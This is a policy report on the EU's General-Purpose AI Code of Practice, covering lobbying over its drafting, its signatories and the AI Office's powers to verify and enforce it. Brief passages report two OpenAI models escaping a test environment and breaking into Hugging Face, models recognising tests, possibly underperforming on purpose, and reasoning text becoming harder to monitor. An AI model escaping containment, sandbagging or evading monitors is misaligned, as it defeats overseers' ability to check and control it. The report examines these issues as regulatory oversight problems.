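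In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl alleged that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Euronews reported that the two groups relied on interviews and lobbying papers. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the groups named.

In June, the same groups also complained to the Ombudsman that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. This was the least visible stage, because the chairs published no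 draft between March and July.

The Commission has a legal defence for the separate workshops. Article 56 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process", so the legislators had already given providers a special role. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver had also written that providers matter because they would have to reduce risks "they are uniquely placed to address".

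When the code came out, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, invited providers to sign it. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That was a sensible thing to tell providers, but it is hardly reassuring to anyone worried about industry capture.

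These replies justify giving providers access but don't explain what the companies got from it. Some in industry thought civil society was in control. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns of overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous rules.

### What changed between the drafts

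*EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, compares the third draft with the final text. The table combines some of its findings with the wording of the drafts.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Discrimination on the main list of risks (first draft), then optional (third draft) | Off the compulsory list, but companies must look for other risks | Weaker than the first draft, stronger than the third |
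| Outside evaluation | A separate commitment (third draft) | Kept in an appendix, with exceptions | Small |
| Whistleblowers | A separate promise not to retaliate (third draft) | Part of promoting a "healthy risk culture" | Weaker |
| Security | A named minimum standard (third draft) | The company sets its own goal, within limits | Slightly weaker |
| Public summaries | For every model (third draft) | Not for models as safe as earlier ones | Weaker |
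| Incident records | Kept for three years (third draft) | Kept for five years | Stronger |
| Copyright | "Best efforts" (third draft) | Firm commitments | Stronger |

The change on fundamental rights drew the most protest. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among six main systemic risks, but by the third it was no longer on the main list. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter from civil society groups to Virkkunen, objected that the draft now addressed fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent only through voluntary measures in an appendix. The final code partly reversed the change. It requires companies to carry out a structured search for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones, but a company can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

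Companies had argued that the code shouldn't go beyond the Act, but that doesn't justify moving discrimination, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. However, the same definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The drafters could have moved discrimination for that reason, without any lobbying.

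Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise the definition itself in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They see no reason why widespread discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. If they are right, much of the fault lies with the legislators, and a better-drafted code could have corrected only part of it.

Hacker and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the choice mattered. They describe how Grok, xAI's model, produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X. The civil society letter had warned about this kind of harm, and xAI had signed the safety chapter. If the compulsory list had included such images, xAI would have had to analyse the risk and justify it to the AI Office. That might not have prevented the harm, especially since the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone.

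Neither side got everything it wanted on outside evaluation. Providers generally preferred to assess themselves, while civil society groups wanted compulsory outside audits. The final code still requires outside evaluation, but it exempts models that are at least as safe as an earlier one and models whose providers searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The third draft had similar exemptions, so moving the duty to an appendix made it less prominent without changing it much.

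The whistleblower promise was weakened more, from a plain commitment not to retaliate to one of several signs of a healthy risk culture. That leaves a company more room to argue about what it promised. The drafts don't show who asked for this change. Workers still have some protection because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

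The security requirement has weakened less than it seems. The third draft required at least "SL3", a protection level defined by the American research organisation RAND. Freshfields notes that SL3 is now only an optional reference point. But signatories must still plan for insiders and small professional teams, which closely match the attackers RAND designed SL3 to stop.

### Letters from companies and Washington

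Pressure also came from outside the working groups. By late April 2025, the US government's mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause on the AI Act's main duties, including those on general-purpose AI models.

The Commission refused the pause, and the duties on GPAI models began on time. Neither letter stopped the code, although both may have affected its content. The drafters knew that a company could refuse to sign, and the American letter showed that a refusal would have political support. Drafters under such pressure might soften a passage before any company asks them to.

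### Was the code captured?

Providers clearly had better access than anyone else, but the evidence that they got the text they wanted is much weaker. Some changes helped them, but the firmer copyright commitments and the longer record-keeping went against them. Equal numbers of weaker and stronger changes wouldn't show balance, because keeping incident records for two more years adds little work for a company, while publishing fewer summaries leaves outsiders knowing less about its models.

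The drafts show what changed but not who asked for it, so they alone aren't enough to count the changes that industry requested and others opposed. The AI Office could make this count possible next time by publishing the written submissions, the minutes of meetings with providers and a short reason for each major change. The chairs' discussions of trade secrets could stay confidential.

The available evidence shows that industry influenced the code, but not that industry captured it. The strongest evidence of capture is the treatment of fundamental rights, where the duty became weaker despite public objections and a related harm followed. However, it has not been shown that companies, rather than the Act's definition, caused the change.

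### Who controls the next version?

Under the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews of the code, particularly as new standards emerge. The Act doesn't require independent chairs, published drafts or a place for civil society in a revision. The Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, so it could refuse to endorse a weak revision, but the AI Office will largely decide how open the next round is.

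The European Commission can also influence what the code means without revising it. Its October 2026 report on how companies should allocate responsibility for risk includes a detailed checklist for one measure. It gives less detail on the risk culture measure, where the whistleblower promise ended up. Such guidance can strengthen a vague commitment or let it lose force, and it doesn't go through a drafting process with 1,000 participants.

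The Commission's guidelines can also conflict with the code. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the two, including on reporting energy consumption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

If there were a harmonised standard, providers could rely on it instead of the code, and a committee like JTC 21 would draft the rules instead of independent chairs. Companies can influence the vote on such a committee through several national delegations at once, and the public can't see whom its members work for.

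## Who has signed the GPAI Code, and what have they done under it?

Most of the big AI developers outside China have signed the Code's safety chapter, with Meta the main exception. What the signatories have done since is harder to find out, because they don't have to publish their full Model Reports. Their published documents describe in some detail how they test models, but leave them a lot of freedom over what to do with the results.

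### The list of signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code:

- seven large or well-known developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI;
- 14 others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

Euronews reported 26 signatories at the start of August 2025, and the European Commission's page listed 28 in April 2026. By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, eight small organisations, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and one new signatory, AI Studio Delta, had been added.

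The Commission gives no reason for the change on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them from a list that any "potential future provider" could join. The number of signatories fell by a quarter, but none of the eight was a leading developer, so the raw count is a poor measure of uptake.

### How many of the most advanced models does the code cover?

Companies whose models carry no systemic risk may also sign the safety chapter if they specify which models they will apply it to. The Commission's list names only the companies that signed, so any figure for models is a rough estimate. Eight developers outside China seem the most likely to have trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. All of them except Meta (seven of eight, or 88%) have signed the safety chapter. If Alibaba,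 Baidu and DeepSeek also have such models on the EU market, the share falls to seven of 11, or 64%.

If these companies release similar numbers of models, the code covers between two thirds and nine tenths of the models above the threshold. Including more Chinese developers, or the chip maker Nvidia, would lower the estimate. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* is vaguer but consistent with this estimate, stating that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

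### The companies that stayed out

xAI has kept to the safety chapter since 2025. When it announced its decision, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. In May 2026 Christoph described Meta as the most prominent company outside the code, and in September it was still not on the list of signatories.

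Kaplan had a point that the code goes further than the Act. For example, the Act doesn't explicitly require outside evaluators. His complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because by refusing to sign the code, Meta gave up the most detailed account available of how to meet its duties under the Act.

No Chinese developer has signed, and none of the three large ones appears to have publicly explained why. One possible reason is that several Chinese developers let anyone download their models. They can reach European users without building a business in Europe, so they have less to lose from a bad relationship with the Commission.

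### Why signing was easy

The code has attracted signatories much more successfully than the GDPR codes, mostly because few companies are eligible, those companies have the legal duty whether or not they sign, and the Commission has promised signatories easier treatment. The details of that promise make refusing to sign look even less attractive.

The European Commission expects a company that does not sign the code to report its own measures and explain why they are sufficient, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the code. Meta may therefore have to work through the code in detail even though it has not signed. It can also expect more requests for access to its models throughout each model's life.

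Signing also carried little risk at first. The European Commission promised that, for a year from August 2025, it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they failed to implement all of it immediately. This was sensible because the duties began to apply three weeks after the code came out, but it let companies gain goodwill by signing and then spend a year catching up. Signatures from 2025 are therefore weak evidence that companies were ready to comply.

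Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Members get a say in how the AI Office interprets the code's vaguer passages, which could benefit them more than the lighter paperwork.

The GPAI Code has about an eighth as many signatories as the AI Act's other code, on marking AI-generated content, but a much larger share of eligible organisations has almost certainly signed it. The marking code had more than 180 signatories when the rules behind it began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Those could be a tiny share of the organisations eligible to sign, because the Commission opened the marking code to a much larger group: companies that develop AI systems, organisations that use them and firms that sell tools for marking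 or detecting AI content.

### What OpenAI has published

The clearest example of a document written for the code is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It serves as both the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office and the framework that a Californian law requires. OpenAI still uses its earlier Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for severe risks.

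OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could carry out the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

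Before release, OpenAI tests its models against preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached the tier because it couldn't rule that out. It won't release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards.

This is a reasonable procedure, and more specific than anything in Article 55. It has two obvious gaps when set beside the code.

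The code calls for measurable risk levels for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI gives no tiers for it and describes its approach as "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release works better for this risk than testing it beforehand. That may well be true of influence operations, which depend on how people use a model over weeks or months. But the company still has not published a level of manipulation that would stop a release.

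Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code requires them all to assess, but OpenAI's list contains only those four. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Widespread discrimination would be hard to fit into that definition, although the AI Act includes harm to fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk.

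The full version given to the AI Office may cover both subjects better. But an outsider who reads the summary can't predict what OpenAI would do in a difficult case, because deciding whether a model has reached a tier depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### Model reports, outside evaluators and incidents

The code's other products are less visible. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, with its major releases (OpenAI, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, 2026). These include some of the same information as a Model Report, but OpenAI was publishing them before the code existed. For the code's other two chapters, OpenAI has a form through which customers can request model documentation and anyone can complain about its copyright compliance.

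In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. An assessor inside the company can learn much more than one who only sends questions to a finished model. But OpenAI designed this pilot, and it isn't evidence of what other signatories do.

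Incident reports are the least visible of all because companies send them to the AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

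If Benifei was right, OpenAI either missed the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, published before the deadline passed, or decided that the incident didn't qualify. But he may have been wrong, because the AI Office could have received a confidential report that members of the Parliament never saw. A public register listing only the date and type of each report would settle such questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

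### How good are the safety frameworks?

No published study seems to score signatories against the final code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matches passages from companies' public documents to each safety measure in the third draft. This shows which measures had precedents in the industry, but the paper does not score the companies.

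The best substitute is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

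They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice found anywhere in the group on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are based on what companies have written down, so a company with good habits and a short document would score badly. The criteria are similar to the code's measures but not the same, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company complies with 18% of the code. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

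The combined score of 54% is the more useful figure because it counts practices that at least one company had already adopted, so nobody can dismiss it as unrealistic. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks or airlines without new science.

The code directly covers several of the areas where companies scored lowest. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they already had.

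Signing the code doesn't predict a good score either, since the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring companies both signed it. But the study came out only five months after the code, and before OpenAI's new framework. If signatories are taking the code seriously, a repeat of the study should find clear improvement in these areas.

### Who is responsible for the risk?

Commitment 8 is useful for comparing companies' promises with their published practice because its requirements are simple. Under Measure 8.1, a company must define four responsibilities, assign them to people or bodies, and describe the result in its framework. The European Commission's October 2026 study of the commitment found that this measure needed more clarification than the other two, on resources and risk culture.

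The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes an example of how a company can organise itself. A company that follows the example counts as meeting the measure, but companies may organise themselves differently.

| Responsibility | The task | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the whole process | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks | Executives who run research or products |
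| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check on them | A chief risk officer or similar, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the process works | A head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

The third role is the most likely to cause friction, because it gives a senior person with no product to launch the job of overseeing those who have one. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies on almost the same criterion, whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes such a post, its Responsible Scaling Officer, in detail. Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without explaining it. OpenAI scored 0%. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which is different from having an executive who is accountable for the result.

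OpenAI's 2026 framework has a separate chapter on allocating responsibility for risk, so its score of zero may be out of date. The code could plausibly have led to the new chapter, although California's law would have pushed the company in the same direction.

Assurance is weaker across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal audit. That doesn't necessarily breach the code. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that the code lets companies decide who provides assurance and how to organise it. The paper also warns that assurance for advanced AI mostly covers narrow technical questions and largely ignores the risks of using a model inside the company before release. OpenAI's four assessors partly fit that description. They can examine whether its safeguards work, but a board also needs to know whether anyone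 would delay a launch if the safeguards didn't work.

### Can signatories leave or loosen their promises?

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory can withdraw at any time. A signatory can also opt out of a chapter, but it can't drop individual measures the way platforms did under the disinformation code. No leading AI developer left the Commission's list of signatories in the months before enforcement of the AI Act began.

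A company that left the safety chapter would be in the same position as Meta on safety, and would presumably also lose its seat on the taskforce. A company already doing most of what the code asks would lose more than it gained by leaving. Leaving becomes more attractive if one commitment becomes very burdensome, for example by requiring the company to hold back a model that a rival outside the code has already matched.

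The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the next review is due by July 2027, and it will invite signatories to sign any updated text. A company that dislikes the new version could decline to sign it, which would attract less attention than withdrawing from the code. It is unclear whether such a company could continue to rely on the old version.

A signatory can also weaken its own framework while staying in the code. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer or weaker over time without a clear justification. Several measured risk relative to what competitors had released, so if one company lowered its standard, the others could use that to justify lowering theirs.

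Anthropic, the company with the highest score, is the most prominent case since the code came out. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It did not have to leave the code to do this, and the change does not appear to breach the code. Anthropic must still hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, but a company under commercial pressure can revise those criteria too.

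The code makes such changes harder to hide from the regulator. Each time a signatory updates its framework, it has to record what it changed and why, and the AI Office receives the new version. The public has no right to see that record, so outsiders often have to compare the two versions and guess why they differ.

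## Can the AI Office check what providers tell it?

The AI Office sees much more information than the public does, but almost all of it comes from the companies it supervises. It has strong legal powers to check their claims. It can demand internal documents, test a model itself and ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But only about 40 people work in the unit that would do the testing, and nobody yet knows how to check some of the most important claims.

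### What the company knows

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company chooses the tasks, the time testers spend on them and the tools the model gets, then writes up the result. It can do all this honestly and still reach a conclusion that is too reassuring, because testers who expect a model to fail may stop early. The AI Office reads the write-up but doesn't see the tests the company chose not to run.

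The Office can check the random samples in each Model Report, but the code requires only five per test. If the testers gave up too early in a tenth of their attempts, five samples have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of those attempts. The company draws the samples itself, so the Office has to trust that they are random.

Much of a Model Report consists of the provider's judgements. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the code lets providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" or in line with the "state of the art", provided they justify the choice. This keeps the code adaptable but leaves it open to different interpretations and harder to enforce. To dispute a provider's justification, the Office needs people who know roughly as much about testing as the provider's staff.

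### The power to ask and the power to test

Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach first. Its request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the provider remains responsible even if its lawyers write the reply. The Commission has used this power since August 2026. It could also use the power to solve the sampling problem, by requesting the complete log of a test and choosing the samples itself.

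The European Commission's text of *Article 92* adds the power to evaluate a model. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board first, and it needs one of two grounds:

- it wants to assess compliance, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from its Scientific Panel.

Christoph treats an alert as a condition for the second ground, but the phrase "in particular" suggests that an alert is only the main example. If so, the Office could perhaps use the second ground to test a few claims after every major release without waiting for an alert, whereas testing under the first ground is a last resort. A company might object that a spot check isn't an investigation, and the courts would then have to decide.

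The article mentions access through programming interfaces, which is how ordinary business customers use a model, and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, goes much further and lets the European Commission ask for the weights, access to the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

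The rule on logging matters because a company that saw the evaluators' questions could train its next model to handle them, much as car makers tuned their cars to the laboratory test.

Most of these checks will come late, though. Providers normally have until the day of release to give the Office a Model Report, and the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Because of this exemption, it was unclear how far the Act applied when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July.

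### Who else can raise the alarm?

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped write the code. The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

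*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, to support an alert. The AI Office must then decide whether to act on the alert or close it within two weeks of receiving all the information it asked for. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of the members support doing so. The Office can refuse, and if it agrees, only the members assigned to the task see the provider's answer.

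The panel has expertise but limited funding and access to models. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative appear to be unpaid. Members also have no access to a model unless the Commission appoints them to evaluate it.

Employees know things that no document shows, such as whether colleagues repeated a test until it gave a convenient result. Since November 2025, people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders, have been able to report breaches anonymously through a whistleblower tool (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A tip proves little by itself, but the Office can use it to identify exactly which document to request under Article 91.

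Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission too. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to give their names, explain why they qualify and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. Many of them depend on the provider they would be accusing, and they see only the released product, so they will probably complain more readily about missing documentation than about safety. The general public's complaint tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises, so a research group that finds a dangerous flaw in a model itself has no formal route of its own, though it can still write to the Office or publish its findings.

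Outside evaluators may be the best informed of these people, but a company normally chooses its own. When the European Commission appoints an expert instead, its rules require it to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution given how close TÜV was to PIP. But many of the people with the most practice in testing advanced models got it by working with the companies, so a strict reading of this rule would leave the Commission with few candidates.

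### How many people does the AI Office have?

In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the evaluation unit. Two days later, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. In late September the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 (cited by Uuk). The safety and evaluation figures probably all refer to the same unit, which hardly changed in size as it gained its powers.

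Eight developers outside China probably have models above the compute threshold. If the safety team has 38 people, that is fewer than five per developer.

The Office's workload has also grown. The Digital Omnibus made it the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and of AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. Since August it has had to enforce the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices for these systems, according to the European Commission.

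The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says the posts should become available during 2027, although ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the extra staff as if they were already arriving. If the Commission fills all the posts, the two units will have about 110 people. Pour Demain, a policy group that wants stronger enforcement, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

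The team that enforces the DSA is larger and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. *Answer for question E-001868/25* (Virkkunen, 2025) gives a figure of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025, which appears to have been the team's target. The team also has more services to watch.

The UK's AI Security Institute had over 150 staff by early 2025, when about 30 people at the AI Office worked on implementing the Act, according to the European Business Review, which was arguing for more staff in Brussels. The institute started with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. The AI Office can legally require companies to give it access to their models, which the UK institute cannot, but it is short of people to test them.

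### What the tests can't show

More staff wouldn't help much if they relied on the wrong tests. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, which are standard question sets for comparing models. They used a language model to match each question to the abilities and tendencies that companies should consider under the code, and compared its judgements with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

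On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and another 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. No question in any of the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research autonomously. A company therefore can't use good scores on these benchmarks to show that it has controlled the code's main risks.

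Tests for those risks do exist, but Prandi and colleagues left out specialised ones, such as SecureBio's, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The study's sample also excluded the companies' own risk tests, which matter most in a Model Report.

A newer problem, which also affects the specialised tests, is that models often recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better than they would with customers. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. This should affect tests of ability less, unless a model deliberately underperforms.

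Testers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If that text stops reflecting how the model reaches its decisions, the code's promise to let outsiders read it becomes much less useful. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), and the Scientific Panel held a special meeting in October that covered the subject.

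The deeper access in the July regulation might help. Evaluators who can change a model's internal state could try to stop it from recognising that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. These methods are still experimental, and the Office would need some of the few people who can use them.

### Would checking compute and rerunning tests work?

In November 2026, three policy groups, including Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and evaluation results.

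An inspector can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed used and the training time. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the model reaches the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days.

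A second estimate of training compute uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a small piece of text), so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 4.2 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁵ operations. This rule of thumb leaves out later stages of training, but a large gap between the two estimates would need explaining. It could reveal an undeclared training run. There was a similar mismatch between PIP's orders for silicone and its output of implants.

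This check would be most useful for a company that claims to be just below the threshold. The leading developers are well above it, and the exact total is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. The inspector would also depend on the company's own logs unless a cloud provider or electricity supplier could confirm them, and many of the data centres are outside the EU.

Rerunning evaluations checks safety more directly, but small differences in the results mean little. Suppose a company reports that its model completed 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and the AI Office runs 100 similar tasks and gets 26. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. With 1,000 tasks in each test, the same six-point gap would be strong evidence that the true success rates differed. The cause could be dishonesty, but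 it could also be a different version of the model or better tools, so the Model Report has to describe the original test in enough detail for the AI Office to repeat it.

An exact repeat would also reproduce the company's mistakes. The Office would learn more by trying to get the model to perform dangerous tasks that the company said it couldn't do. Success would show that the company underestimated the risk. A failed attempt would show much less, because a more skilled team might succeed. The Office could do this for two or three of the most important tests per release, which seems feasible for a small unit. Companies wouldn't know in advance which tests it would choose.

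### Which commitments can the AI Office check?

The table sorts the safety chapter's ten commitments by the kind of check each one needs. The sorting is rough because some parts of most commitments are easier to check than others.

| Commitment | How the Office can check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write and update a safety framework | From documents | Whether staff follow it |
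| Deliver Model Reports | From documents | Whether the contents are true |
| Allocate responsibility for risk | From documents | Whether anyone would really delay a launch |
| Keep records and publish summaries | From documents | Work that nobody recorded |
| Analyse the risks | With model access | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Put safeguards in place | With model access | Attacks that nobody tried |
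| Protect the model from theft | With access to the company's systems | Insiders, and intruders better than the testers |
| Report serious incidents | From documents, for reported incidents only | Incidents that the company hid or never noticed |
| Identify the risks | From documents for the four compulsory risks; not checkable now for the rest | Risks that nobody has thought of |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Not checkable now | The right answer, since nobody has agreed on one |

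A company could keep every commitment that the Office can check from documents and still sell a dangerous model. These commitments are still worth checking, because a company that can't deliver a report on time probably has worse problems, and because checking them doesn't require people who can test models. The compliance unit could do most of the checking, so the safety unit could focus on risk analysis and safeguards, where access to the model makes the most difference.

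The decision on whether a risk is acceptable is the hardest to supervise, but the code requires each Model Report to state the conditions under which its justification would fail. A company might write, for example, that its reasoning no longer holds if users find a reliable way around a particular safeguard. The Office can't prove that the original decision was right, but it can watch for those conditions and ask for a new justification when one occurs.

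## Will the Commission punish a provider that falls short?

The Commission will probably punish a provider that falls short, but slowly, and it is more likely to secure binding promises than to impose a large fine. It issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, almost two years after it opened the case, and has fined two more companies since. Under the AI Act, it had sent three rounds of questions by 6 December 2026 but had not opened formal proceedings against anyone. The maximum fine is too small to make a company delay a valuable model for long, so compliance depends a good deal on whether providers believe the Commission would take a model off the market.

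### From a dialogue to a fine

Under *Article 93*, the AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the provider about what is wrong. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce a risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

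The dialogue is optional. With or without it, the Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

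The first item oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider skips a test, the Commission can't use that item to make the provider run it. The Commission has to either evaluate the model itself and find a serious concern, which takes staff it is short of, or go straight to a restriction or a fine. Binding commitments avoid both routes, so the Commission has a practical reason to prefer them for safety problems.

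However, Article 101 doesn't list breaking a binding commitment as a separate ground for fines. If a provider breaks one, the Commission can reopen the case, but it may then have to prove the original breach.

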